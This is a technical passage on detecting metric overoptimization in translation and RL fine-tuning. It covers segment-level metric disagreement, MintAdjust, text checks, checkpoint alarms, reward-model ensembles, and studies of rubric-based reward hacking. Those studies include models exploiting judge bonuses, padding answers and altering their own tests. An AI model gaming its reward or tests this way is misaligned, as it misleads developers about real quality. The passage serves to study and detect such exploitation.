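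$$\log\frac{P(i \text{ preferred})}{P(j \text{ preferred})} = a_i - a_j + b\,\log\frac{\ell_i}{\ell_j}$$

Setting the lengths equal removes the last term and leaves the difference between the models. This correction lowered the preference for the feedback models over the references by about 5 percentage points, but the larger feedback model was still preferred to the references about 65 percent of the time. Length also explained about a third of the larger model's advantage over the ordinary model of the same size. Copying explained none of it, because the feedback model shared slightly fewer word pairs with the source (46.0 percent) than the ordinary model did (48.9 percent).

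The correction is reliable only if length has the same effect for every model. If one model uses its extra words for key points and another for padding, a single coefficient $b$ will penalize the first too much and the second too little. Measuring coverage directly is safer. Someone who has not seen any outputs can list the key points of a few dozen sources before tuning starts, and annotators can then count how many of those points each model's summaries contain.

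## Comparing the metrics segment by segment

An average score can show that a model's output changed, but not which segments changed. Suppose chrF falls by one point over a test set of 1,000 segments. The model may have reworded every segment a little and lost one point on each, or it may have ruined 20 segments, losing 50 points on each, and left the other 980 alone. In the first case the model may be fine, but in the second it has a serious fault.

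The opening case leaves this question unanswered even when we look at all its scores. Pombal and colleagues scored the greedy and the COMET-selected English-to-Chinese translations on nine metrics:

| Metric | Greedy | Selected with COMET | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | 43.23 | 39.75 | −3.48 |
| BLEU | 44.46 | 40.21 | −4.25 |
| COMET | 87.22 | 88.38 | +1.16 |
| BLEURT | 72.89 | 72.55 | −0.34 |
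| COMETKiwi | 81.23 | 81.95 | +0.72 |
| XCOMET, with reference | 87.27 | 87.95 | +0.68 |
| XCOMET, without reference | 84.31 | 85.58 | +1.27 |
| MetricX, with reference (lower is better) | 1.40 | 1.30 | −0.10 |
| MetricX, without reference (lower is better) | 1.34 | 1.17 | −0.17 |

Six of the nine scores improved. The XCOMET and MetricX scores both improved more without the reference than with it. That could be because the new translations were worded more freely, or because the reference exposed errors that are hard to detect from the source alone.

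Selecting by COMET may not explain the whole fall in BLEU. The candidates for MBR decoding are random samples, whose wording tends to be less predictable than that of greedy output. Even when Pombal and colleagues chose among the samples by BLEU itself, the score was 44.34, slightly below the greedy score. Under COMET selection, using 50 candidates instead of 20 raised both COMET (to 88.72) and BLEU (to 40.93), which is odd if selecting by COMET lowers BLEU. A random candidate from the same pool would therefore be a better baseline than greedy output for isolating COMET's effect.

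### Counting the quadrants

To find out where the averages come from, an evaluator can pair the old and new output for each segment $i$ and compute two changes:

$$\Delta_i^{\text{opt}} = M_{\text{opt}}(\text{new}_i) - M_{\text{opt}}(\text{old}_i), \qquad \Delta_i^{\text{held}} = M_{\text{held}}(\text{new}_i) - M_{\text{held}}(\text{old}_i)$$

$M_{\text{opt}}$ is the optimized metric and $M_{\text{held}}$ a held-out one. For MetricX the signs need reversing. chrF is a better held-out metric than BLEU here, because BLEU gives many single segments a score of zero. The evaluator then plots one dot per segment, with the held-out change on the horizontal axis and the optimized change on the vertical axis, and counts the dots in each quadrant. With COMET as the optimized metric and chrF as the held-out one, the quadrants mean roughly this:

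| | chrF falls | chrF rises |
|---|---|---|
| **COMET rises** | Freer wording, or exploitation | Probably better |
| **COMET falls** | Probably worse | Wording closer to the reference, or an improvement that COMET misses |

A segment's COMET score can fall even when MBR decoding used COMET to choose the translation. The decoding compares the candidates with each other, whereas the evaluation compares the chosen translation with the real reference.

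The plot uses changes in score because raw scores partly measure how hard each segment is. DiIanni and Deutsch (2025), in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, show this with an artificial metric that receives only the source text, so it cannot tell a good translation from a bad one. On English-to-German data from 2024, its raw scores still correlated 0.26 with human scores, more than those of COMETKiwi (0.23) or chrF (0.14). When they instead correlated the differences between translations of the same segment, the artificial metric's correlation was zero, as it should be. COMET's was 0.32, BLEURT's 0.28, chrF's 0.19 and BLEU's 0.15.

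These correlations are low, so a single dot means very little. A correlation of 0.19 implies that differences in human scores account for less than 4 percent of the variation in chrF's differences. Some of the rest is noise in the human scores, but an evaluator still needs hundreds of dots to see a pattern. Counting the dots limits the influence of any one segment. DiIanni and Deutsch found that one extreme outlier could distort their correlation, and a line fitted through the dots has the same weakness. But a count ignores the size of the changes, so it makes sense to list the largest ones separately.

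The next step is to repeat the count for a control pair of systems whose difference did not come from tuning to a metric. Two imperfect metrics will disagree on many segments whatever the systems are, so the useful figure is how many more segments the tuned pair has in the COMET-up, chrF-down quadrant than the control pair. If a third of 500 segments are in that quadrant, the margin of error on that share is about 4 percentage points, or more if segments from the same document tend to change together.

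Someone then has to read the segments. Zouhar and colleagues list 2,075 segments in the WMT 2023 English-to-Chinese test set used in the opening case, and a third of that is nearly 700. A bilingual reader could read 50 random segments from the quadrant and the 50 with the largest falls in chrF, without knowing which translation is new. The random sample shows how common a fault is, and the second set is more likely to include the worst damage. Some segments where both metrics rise belong in the sample too, because the metrics may share an error.

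### The segments in the opening case

As a control, Pombal and colleagues compared greedy output from the 70-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter versions of Tower-v2. COMET and chrF changed in the same direction on more than 70 percent of segments. When the researchers compared COMET-selected output with greedy output, the two metrics changed in the same direction on about 63 percent of segments. On roughly 33 percent, COMET scored the COMET-selected translation higher and chrF did not.

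Total disagreement therefore rose only moderately, from less than 30 percent to about 37 percent. The bigger difference is that nearly all of it now favored COMET. Pombal and colleagues conclude that a minority of segments causes the disagreement between the averages. A few ruined passages can't explain disagreement on a third of the test set, but a few could still be hidden among several hundred harmless paraphrases.

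The control pair is not ideal because the larger model's average COMET score is only 0.10 points higher than the smaller one's, while selection raises the score by 1.16. A large real improvement also changes how the dots spread over the quadrants, so a pair with a COMET gain close to 1.16 and no metric tuning would be a fairer comparison.

Pombal and colleagues also found that when chrF did not change, COMET rose by almost two points on average. Under the published conversion, a gain of that size would ordinarily mean that humans prefer the new system 95 percent of the time. They reject that reading and call the pattern a distortion of COMET's scores.

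But something like this already follows from the two averages. A fitted regression line passes through the point for the average changes, here about −3.5 on chrF and +1.2 on COMET. Since the two metrics usually rise together, the line slopes upward, so it must be above +1.2 on COMET where the chrF change is zero. The result would be the same whether COMET scored the new translations too high or chrF scored them too low.

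A weaker form of the pattern also appeared when translations were selected with BLEURT and only scored with COMET. COMET's relationship with chrF can therefore shift even when COMET isn't used for selection.

Human scores provide better evidence about which metric was wrong. Using English-to-Chinese data from WMT 2024, Pombal and colleagues compared two systems with the same four competitors, none of which had used COMET. The two systems were Tower-v2 with COMET selection and GPT-4, which human judges had rated best in that direction. Here too, COMET scored Tower-v2 too high relative to the difference in human scores. Selection is the most likely reason, but the two systems also differ in other ways. Human scores for Tower-v2's greedy output would have helped isolate the effect of selection.

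### Correcting the optimized metric

Pombal and colleagues use this shift between metrics to correct the optimized metric's scores. Their method, MintAdjust, estimates what COMET score a translation would normally get, given its scores on other metrics. It needs no human ratings and works as follows:

1. Take translations from a system that did not use COMET to choose its output. In the main experiment, these were Tower-v2's greedy translations of the WMT 2024 test set.
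2. Score each one with COMET and with four other metrics: chrF, COMETKiwi, XCOMET and MetricX.
3. For each language pair, train a random forest to predict the COMET score from the other four. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, here 1,000 trees with at most four successive yes-or-no splits each.
4. Score the translations of every competing system with the four other metrics, and use the forest's predictions in place of their COMET scores.
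5. Average the predictions for each system and rank the systems.

The earlier statistical model shows how much such a correction can achieve when the held-out metric's error has a correlation of 0.6 with the optimized metric's error. Among untuned outputs, the best linear prediction of the optimized metric is 0.8 times the held-out score (a covariance of 1.6 divided by a variance of 2). Selection raised the held-out metric by 2.26, so the corrected gain is 1.81. This is much closer to the real gain of 1.41 than the uncorrected gain of 2.83 is. Under pure exploitation, quality didn't change, but the held-out metric rose by 1.70, so the corrected gain is still 1.36. The correction removes only about half of the false gain here because the held-out metric shares some of the optimized metric's error.

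To test MintAdjust, Pombal and colleagues again used soft pairwise accuracy, which is one minus the gap between the metric's p-value and the human p-value, averaged over pairs of systems. Thompson, Mathur and colleagues calculate the p-values with a permutation test in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (2024). A program randomly swaps or keeps the two systems' scores on each segment, computes the difference between the systems' averages, and repeats this 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of random differences at least as large as the actual difference. If the first system leads by 10 points and only 1 percent of the random differences reach 10, the p-value is 0.01. A value near 0.5 means the test can't tell which system is better, and a value near 1 means the first system is worse.

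Ordinary pairwise accuracy only checks whether the metric picks the same winner as the humans. Soft pairwise accuracy also penalizes unjustified confidence. If the human p-value is 0.5 and the metric's is 0, the metric gets half credit for that pair.

Pombal and colleagues averaged over the pairs that included Tower-v2 with COMET selection. Against all competitors, MintAdjust scored 0.8278 and uncorrected COMET 0.8277, so the correction made almost no difference on average. It helped in most of the 11 translation directions, but a large loss from English to Ukrainian, where MintAdjust scored 0.715 and COMET 0.814, canceled almost all the gains. Against the strongest competitors (GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro), MintAdjust scored 0.6846 and COMET 0.6775. About 60 percent of that small advantage came from one direction, Japanese to Chinese.

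The results for individual directions show a more basic problem. These are some of the scores against the strongest competitors:

| Direction | COMETKiwi | COMET | MintAdjust | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Czech | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.019 |
| English to Spanish | 0.584 | 0.584 | 0.585 | 0.416 |
| English to Japanese | 0.301 | 0.301 | 0.316 | 0.699 |
| Japanese to Chinese | 0.212 | 0.218 | 0.266 | 0.788 |
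| Average of all 11 | 0.648 | 0.678 | 0.685 | 0.456 |

In the Spanish, Japanese and Chinese rows, the COMETKiwi and chrF scores add up to 1. This is what happens if COMETKiwi's p-value is 0 for every pair, meaning Tower-v2 certainly won, and chrF's is 1 for every pair, meaning it certainly lost. chrF's score is then the average human p-value, and COMETKiwi's is one minus that average. A rule that always picked Tower-v2 as the winner, without using the translations, would have scored as well as COMETKiwi in these directions.

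A rule that called every comparison a tie would score at least 0.5, regardless of the human ratings. COMETKiwi, COMET and MintAdjust all scored lower than that on English-to-Japanese and Japanese-to-Chinese translations. MintAdjust reduces the error only slightly, probably because three of its four inputs are neural metrics that also favored Tower-v2.

chrF is no solution either. Its average against all competitors was 0.5958, not far above the minimum for calling everything a tie. It had the best score in 4 of the 11 directions, but it was almost completely wrong about the strongest competitors from English to Czech. COMET selection seems to have lowered Tower-v2's chrF scores whether or not the translations were better than the competition's. A fall in chrF after such tuning is therefore a reason to read the segments, and not much more.

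MintAdjust's score against all competitors rose to 0.8656 when Pombal and colleagues trained it on translations from all the other systems and used only metrics that compare the output with a reference. But rescaling the same metrics and averaging them for each segment gave 0.8457, so much of the improvement came from the choice of metrics. Pombal and colleagues also tried several combinations on the same human data, so the best one may do less well on new data.

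Even a weak correction can help an evaluator choose which segments to read. The evaluator can subtract each segment's predicted COMET score from its actual score and start with the largest positive differences. This method uses several held-out metrics at once, whereas the quadrant plot uses only one.

### Checking the text itself

Some faults are easier to find in the text than in any score. A program can check every output for the wrong language, an unusual length, repetition or copied source text. The evaluator should run the same checks on the old and new outputs, because the change in the error rate is more informative than the rate itself.

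A metric's average can hide a large number of outputs in the wrong language. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) used MetricX and COMETKiwi to select the best translation of each of 3,277 documents from the outputs of seven models. A language identification program then flagged 154 of the selected translations as being in the wrong language. That is less than 5 percent overall, but it includes 63 of the 198 translations meant to be in Belarusian, which were in Ukrainian or Russian, and 54 of the 198 meant to be in Kazakh, nearly all of which were in Russian. The paper's final selector subtracts a penalty for the wrong language, which removed every flagged translation. Without the penalty, that selector chose 162 translations in the wrong language, and its average MetricX error score was slightly better, by 0.05.

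Output in the wrong language is hardest to detect with a metric when the two languages are related. Based on the COMET scores Zouhar and colleagues found for Russian and Ukrainian, if a tenth of a model's Russian output were in Ukrainian, its average score would drop by only about 0.006, which is easy to miss. They recommend scoring such outputs as zero before averaging, much as *Mending the Holes* did, which would lower the average by about 0.085.

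Language identification is also sometimes wrong. Nine of the 154 flagged documents were correct Indonesian that the program had labeled as Malay, a closely related language. Someone should read a few flagged outputs in each language before trusting the count.

To check for changes in length, the evaluator can divide the length of each output by that of its source and compare the distribution of ratios before and after tuning. Comparing only averages can hide a change, because truncated and padded outputs cancel out. Whether outputs are likely to get shorter or longer depends on the optimized metric. *Penalizing Length* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested reference-free metrics on 1,759 pairs of translations that differed in length but that two professional annotators had judged equally good. COMETKiwi scored the shorter version higher in 60 percent of cases for translation into English,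 while an LLM judge based on Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the longer one higher in 58 percent. These biases are modest and vary by language, but reinforcement learning could amplify them.

Repetition within an output is easy to count. *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* (2022) describes a rule that flags a translation if its most frequent four-word sequence occurs at least two more times than the most frequent one in the source. In *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025), this kind of rule caught 60 to 80 percent of the hallucinated translations, meaning translations with content unrelated to the source.

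The original version of the rule applies only to the 1 percent of translations with the lowest quality scores. For a tuned model, this restriction could exclude the repetitive outputs the rule is meant to catch, because an exploited metric may give them its highest scores.

A model can also produce the same output for many different sources. *SALTED* (2022) flags an output if at least five source sentences of different lengths share it. This rule would have caught the hotel review that Yan and colleagues' model produced hundreds of times. Short replies such as "Thank you" can trigger the rule even when they are correct, so the comparison with the old model's output matters here too.

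Copied source text is a particular risk with reference-free metrics. *Mending the Holes* reports that training on such a metric led a model to repeat its input, and that the metric gave a perfect score to an exact copy. Language identification finds outputs that are entirely copied but may miss partial copies. The evaluator can find those by computing chrF between each output and its source and looking for segments where the overlap has risen sharply. Some overlap is normal even in good translations because of names, numbers and web addresses.

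Developers now build some of these checks into training. The Tencent Hunyuan Team (2026), in *Hy-MT2*, gives translations with severe repetition or mixed languages a reward of zero. The others get a score between 0 and 1 from an LLM judge, minus a length penalty:

$$P_{\text{len}} = \min\left(0.5 \cdot \frac{|L_{\text{ref}} - L_y|}{L_{\text{ref}}},\; 0.5\right)$$

$L_{\text{ref}}$ is the length of the reference and $L_y$ is the length of the output. With a 40-word reference, a 60-word translation loses 0.25 and a translation of 80 words or more loses 0.5. Passing a check is weaker evidence of quality once the check is part of the reward, because the model may have learned to only just pass it.

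After running the checks, the evaluator can mark the flagged segments on the quadrant plot and calculate how much of the change in the average they account for. Suppose chrF fell by 1.0 over 1,000 segments, and the 20 flagged ones fell by 40 points on average. Those 20 account for 0.8 points of the fall. If the flagged segments instead account for almost none of the fall, the cause is either rewording or a fault that the checks can't detect, such as a fluent sentence of normal length that says something false. To find out which, a bilingual reader has to compare the unflagged segments with their sources.

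## Using disagreement as an alarm during training

The checks on individual segments need a finished model. By then the developer has paid for the whole training run, and the best version of the model may be hundreds of steps back. The developer can also use disagreement between metrics as an alarm during training, with a rule that fires when a held-out metric stops following the optimized one. How reliable the rule must be depends on what the developer does when it fires. Stopping a run does little harm if earlier versions are saved, so some false alarms are acceptable. Concluding that the model has exploited its metric requires much stronger evidence, which a rule good enough for stopping may not provide.

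### Watching a held-out score at every checkpoint

The simplest alarm is based on the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured. The developer saves a copy of the model (a checkpoint) at regular intervals, scores each one on a held-out metric, and stops training when that score starts to fall.

Most recent tests of this idea use rubric-based reinforcement learning, in which an LLM judge checks each answer against a list of criteria and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger and far more expensive judge, both graded the model's answers to a separate set of questions. Both scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then began to fall, while the training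 judge's score climbed to 72 percent. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak.

Yang and colleagues ignore the size of the gap between the judges because a lenient judge scores everything higher, which creates a gap without any exploitation. Constant leniency can't make one curve fall while the other rises, but they acknowledge that this pattern could also come from a stronger judge whose errors change as the model's writing changes. Lexical metrics in translation have this problem whenever a model's wording gets freer, so a falling chrF curve is weaker evidence of exploitation than a falling curve from a good judge.

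Comparing the final model only with the untuned one can also miss exploitation. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a bonus to the judge's score whenever an answer had a chosen irrelevant feature, such as certain words or self-praise, so they knew what exploitation to look for. They tracked the score with and without the bonus. Qwen3-4B learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings. On the medical benchmark HealthBench, the untuned model scored 42.8 and a model trained without any bonus scored 47.4. Two of the three models that exploited a bonus scored 44.4 and 43.2, so they looked like improvements on the untuned model.

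Wang and colleagues date the start of exploitation using both a growing gap between the two scores and a growing share of high-scoring answers that contain the feature. The start ranged from step 68 to step 478. When exploitation developed slowly, the date depended heavily on the thresholds. For a bonus on a particular format, 12 pairs of thresholds gave dates between step 301 and step 443. Developers should therefore not expect an alarm to identify the exact step when exploitation began.

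In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 instead of a single held-out judge. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as satisfied and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected. On medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39 to 65 percent. With a stronger training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent. Counting only newly satisfied criteria is a good idea because it separates what the model is learning in training from habits it already had.

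They also propose a signal that needs no judge. The model writes answers $y$ to a question $x$ with the rubric $C$ in its prompt, and the developer then compares how probable the model finds those answers without and with the rubric:

$$\Delta = \text{average of } \big[\log \pi_\theta(y|x) - \log \pi_\theta(y|x, C)\big] \text{ per token}$$

The average is normally negative, and it approaches zero as the model's writing without the rubric becomes more like its writing with it. In all four training runs, $\Delta$ peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score, whereas the training judge's score was highest at or near the end. The correlation between $\Delta$ and the panel's score was also at least 0.91 in every run, but two curves that both rise for most of a run will correlate anyway, so the timing of the peak is better evidence. Still, 100 steps is a wide margin. When Mahmoud and colleagues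 used HealthBench to test the medical model trained with the weak judge, its score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

Saving checkpoints has let researchers recover translation models that got worse with further training. When Garcia-Estrada and colleagues trained NLLB-200 to translate from Spanish into Yoruba, the last checkpoint scored 3.43 chrF++ points below the untuned model, while the best one scored 0.11 points above it.

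### How many falls should stop a run

A single fall in a held-out score may be noise, so the developer has to decide how many consecutive falls should trigger the alarm. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used simulated training jobs to test a rule that stops a job after $k$ consecutive falls and keeps the best checkpoint. With $k = 2$, the rule caught 99.3 percent of the runs that were exploiting the metric, and 98.3 percent of the jobs it stopped were exploiting runs. It stopped 1.5 percent of the healthy jobs. Stopping every reinforcement learning run halfway through ended 64.5 percent of the healthy jobs, and watching for a plateau in the training loss caught only 38.3 percent of the exploiting runs.

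A higher $k$ isn't always safer, since the rule almost never fired with $k = 4$. In the simulation, exploiting runs peaked 55 to 75 percent of the way through and the scheduler scored them every 15 percent, so usually only two or three scores came after the peak. Scoring every 5 percent saved 24 percent of the planned computation, and scoring every 30 percent saved less than 1 percent.

These results are probably too optimistic, because every simulated run either peaked and fell or kept improving until the end, while real runs often level off. Suppose quality has stopped changing and noise makes every ordering of ten checkpoint scores equally likely. The chance of seeing two falls in a row at least once is then 77 percent, and the chance of seeing three in a row is 23 percent. Two falls in a row are still a reasonable signal to stop training, since a run that has leveled off has little left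 to gain, but they are very weak evidence that the model is exploiting its metric.

### Penalizing disagreement between reward models

Instead of waiting for a score to fall, a developer can put the disagreement into the reward. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They then compared three ways of combining the five rewards $R_i$ for an output:

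$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{worst}} = \min_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{penalty}} = R_{\text{mean}} - \lambda \cdot \text{Var}(R_i)$$

An invented example shows how they differ, with $\lambda = 0.5$:

| Output | Five rewards | Mean | Worst case | With variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Junk that fools one model | 1, 1, 1, 1, 8 | 2.4 | 1.0 | −1.5 |
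| Junk that fools all five | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The mean ranks a bad answer that one model overrates above the good answer. Using the worst-case score or a variance penalty prevents this, but neither helps when all five models make the same mistake.

Coste and colleagues used a larger reward model in place of human judges. They found that the two cautious methods eliminated the decline in best-of-n sampling, even with 12,500 candidates. Final scores were about 30 percent higher than with a single reward model, and about 75 percent higher when the researchers deliberately mislabeled a quarter of the training data. In reinforcement learning, the cautious methods also needed a small KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent the decline. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which lowered the final score considerably.

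Later work has mostly tried to reduce the computation that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) attached three small output layers to one shared network and got similar results to three separate models. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes other approaches, including averaging the weights of several reward models and using mixtures of specialized subnetworks. A shared network saves computation, but its outputs probably share more errors, so disagreement between them would reveal fewer of those errors.

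*Rubric Dropout* gets some of the effect of an ensemble from a single judge. At each training step, it removes a random 30 to 50 percent of the criteria from the reward, so the model can't rely on satisfying the same few every time. On science questions, removing about half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average late-training score for Qwen3-8B from 50.4 to 57.4, without lowering the training judge's score. Dropout reduced exploitation but didn't eliminate it, as the stronger judge's score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout.

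### When every model makes the same mistake

The last row of the invented example shows the main objection to these alarms, though disagreement does often grow when a model is overoptimized, as the alarms require. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, using five pretraining runs with five fine-tuning runs each. The reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. After reinforcement learning against one of them, the reward models disagreed more about the new outputs, especially those from different pretraining runs.

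Ensembles of reward models also helped. When single reward models were used to rerank summaries of Reddit posts, the summaries they ranked highest beat the untuned model's 85.3 percent of the time on average, as scored by a larger reward model. The rate was 87.3 percent for an ensemble whose members had different fine-tuning seeds and 90 percent for one whose members had different pretraining seeds. However, the larger reward model was trained on the same human ratings, and in reinforcement learning its scores showed less exploitation than those of a separate LLM judge.

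Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for exploitation that the ensembles had missed and found five examples. A chat model began to write about half its answers as lists, compared with only 8 percent in the human preference data. Summaries tuned for overall quality doubled in length, as did the passages they copied from their sources. Summaries tuned for factual accuracy became shorter and contained fewer numbers. All the reward models in an ensemble favored these changes, so an alarm based on their disagreement would not have gone off.

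Eisenstein and colleagues' explanation is that ensembles disagree usefully about borderline cases but not necessarily about outputs far from their training data, where every member may extend the same pattern too far. If preferred summaries are slightly longer in the training data, all five reward models can learn that longer is better, and none was trained on a summary long enough to correct this.

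This also best explains why Coste and colleagues got more encouraging results. In their experiment, another reward model labeled the data and judged the outcome, and much of the error was random labeling noise, which affects each seed differently. Eisenstein and colleagues used real human ratings, which can contain consistent biases that every reward model learns.

Newer and more varied judges can still share an error. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model with the stronger judge and compared it with the version from before training. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, but strong judges rating overall quality without the rubric preferred the earlier one. Completeness had improved, while factual correctness, conciseness and relevance had declined. The rubrics mostly rewarded the presence of content, so judges from three companies could agree on the wrong answer when they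 used the same rubric. A team that asks several LLM judges to score translations with identical instructions has the same problem.

All five missed examples in *Helping or Herding?* are easy to measure without a reward model. At every checkpoint, a program can count lists and numbers, compare lengths and find copied passages. These measurements show when a model's outputs have moved outside the range where anyone has tested its metrics, but they don't show whether a longer summary is better.

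### Flagging a model that departs from a trusted one

Another alarm compares the tuned model's behavior with that of a model people already trust. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) tested this on simulated traffic control and pandemic policy. In one traffic task, the reward was for high average speed, but the goal was short journeys. Small models let a car merge onto the highway, while larger ones stopped it on the ramp forever to keep traffic on the main road fast.

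Their detectors used a small model with acceptable behavior as the trusted one and measured how differently it and the model being tested would act in the same situation. Pan and colleagues report AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a problematic model a higher score than an acceptable one. Guessing gives 50 percent. One detector reached 88.9 percent on a traffic bottleneck but 45.2 percent on pandemic policy, while another reached 74.1 and 88.1 percent on the same tasks. Each detector fell below 60 percent on at least one of the five tasks. The tests were also very small. The pandemic task had 13 models, six of them problematic, so its percentages come from only 42 pairs of a problematic and an acceptable model.

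For language models, departure is usually measured by KL divergence from the untuned model. This is a poor alarm because a large improvement also requires a large change, and because some exploitation barely affects it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that a model can exploit a rare feature, such as a flattering tone, with very little change in overall KL divergence. The survey describes newer detectors that look for more specific signs. One, the Cluster Separation Index, flags outputs whose representations inside the reward model are far from the usual ones. Another alters outputs in controlled ways to test whether irrelevant features affect the evaluator's score.

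*Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) tested a set of six detectors on 2,156 episodes labeled by three experts. The set's F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of cases caught, stayed above 75 percent in every setting tested. For a larger unlabeled set of episodes, the researchers required at least three detectors to agree. Only one or two detectors fired in 18.3 percent of the episodes with any alarm, and these episodes often involved subtle or new forms of exploitation. Requiring agreement reduces false alarms, but it can also discard cases that developers don't yet know how to recognize.

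LLMs can also read the outputs directly. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko et al., 2026) tested six language models on 5,021 labeled examples, ranging from padded letters of recommendation to programs that altered their own tests. The models wrongly flagged between 2.2 percent (Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite) and 35.3 percent (GPT-5 Nano) of the clean examples. Four of the stronger models were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate on long tasks involving tools than on the other examples. None of the six categories of exploitation is specific to translation, but these four models were 91 to 95 percent accurate on the nearest one, padding and other gaming of style.

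A detector's misses are harder to count than its false alarms. *EvilGenie* (2025) tests coding models with hidden tests, which serve as a held-out metric. It reviewed every solution that any of its detectors flagged and assumed the rest were legitimate, so its count of exploits is a minimum. It still found a solution that passed the hidden tests by exploiting the task. Similarly, a team that reads only the flagged outputs of a translation model will never learn how many exploits its alarm misses.

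### A small disagreement over Yoruba

Garcia-Estrada and colleagues suspected reward hacking in Yoruba because the larger NLLB model had gained 0.12 on chrF++ but lost 0.006 on COMET.

The rise in chrF++ is too small to mean much. *Navigating the Metrics Maze* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024), the source of the conversion used in the opening case, compared metric differences with human judgments on 6,530 pairs of translation systems. It estimates that a chrF difference of 0.14 predicts the human preference no better than a coin toss. In the NLLB study, the smaller untuned model scores 47.75 for Basque in one table and 47.64 in another, and for Traditional Chinese it scores 13.90 and 14.12. A difference of 0.12 can therefore appear without any training. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues treat a spread of 0.19 to 0.61 points between different KL penalties as a sign that the penalty hardly matters.

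The fall in COMET is harder to dismiss. It is 0.6 points on the 100-point scale, and Kocmi and colleagues estimate that humans agree with a difference of that size slightly more than 80 percent of the time. COMET also fell, by 0.007, when Garcia-Estrada and colleagues trained the same model on English news instead. But chrF++ fell in that run too, by 0.12, so the two metrics no longer disagreed. The disagreement was therefore probably noise, although the change in COMET may be real.

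Even a real fall in COMET would not point to exploitation. A model that exploited COMETKiwi, which made up half the reward, would more likely raise the closely related COMET, as He and colleagues' Czech-to-Ukrainian model did, than lower it. Here COMET fell, while BLEU and BERTScore rose slightly, by 0.08 and 0.003. The model could instead have exploited LaBSE, the other half of the reward, but the results tables omit both the LaBSE score and the total reward, so readers can't check whether the reward rose without a matching improvement in the translations. For Belarusian, the smaller model's metrics disagreed more, with COMET falling by 0.008 and chrF++ rising by 0.36, and the paper doesn't call that reward hacking.

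The strongest reason for doubt is still the control experiment, in which the smaller model learned from human translations instead of a reward:

| Yoruba model | chrF++ | COMET |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model, tuned to the reward | +0.12 | −0.006 |
| Smaller model, tuned to the reward | +0.93 | +0.004 |
| Smaller model, human translations, one pass | +1.28 | −0.011 |
| Smaller model, human translations, three passes | +1.56 | −0.022 |

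Under the conversions in *Navigating the Metrics Maze*, the drop in COMET after three passes implies more than 95 percent confidence that humans prefer the untuned model. The gain in chrF++, treated as a gain in ordinary chrF, implies almost 80 percent confidence that they prefer the trained one. These can't both be right, so at least one of the conversions, which average over many languages, fails for Yoruba.

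This comparison doesn't prove that the reward-tuned model was unharmed. Training on about a thousand human translations may have damaged the smaller model, as Garcia-Estrada and colleagues believe, and no human judged any of the Yoruba translations. But the disagreement gave them only a reason to look at the translations.

### How often an alarm is right

An alarm can catch most exploitation and still usually be wrong, because honest runs may be much more common than exploiting ones. If a share $\pi$ of runs exploit the metric, and the alarm fires on a share $s$ of those and a share $f$ of honest runs, then the share of alarms that are correct is

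$$\frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}$$

Suppose 20 of 100 runs exploit their metric. A sensitive rule fires on 90 percent of those 20 and 60 percent of the other 80, while a strict rule fires on 60 percent of the exploiting runs and 5 percent of the others.

| Rule | Exploiting runs flagged | Honest runs flagged | Alarms that are right | Exploiting runs missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 18 of 20 | 48 of 80 | 27% | 2 |
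| Strict | 12 of 20 | 4 of 80 | 75% | 8 |

A run flagged by the sensitive rule is only slightly more likely to be exploiting its metric than a run picked at random. A flag from the strict rule is real evidence of exploitation, but the absence of a flag isn't very reassuring, since 8 of the 84 runs the rule doesn't flag are exploiting their metric.

The choice between the rules depends on how much harm a missed exploiting run would do and how much work a check takes. If a human check follows every alarm, the sensitive rule requires 50 more checks than the strict one and finds 6 more exploiting runs. The extra checks are worthwhile if catching one more exploiting run justifies the work of about eight checks. A company about to release a translation model for medical leaflets might accept that extra work, while a researcher comparing dozens of small experiments probably would not.

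In Fernandes and colleagues' 16 decoder comparisons, the sensitive rule "COMET rises and BLEU falls" would have caught all five declines in the human rating, but with a false-alarm rate of 55 percent. Requiring BLEU to fall by more than two points would have caught four of the five with no false alarms, but that threshold fits those data and would have failed in the older BLEURT experiment.

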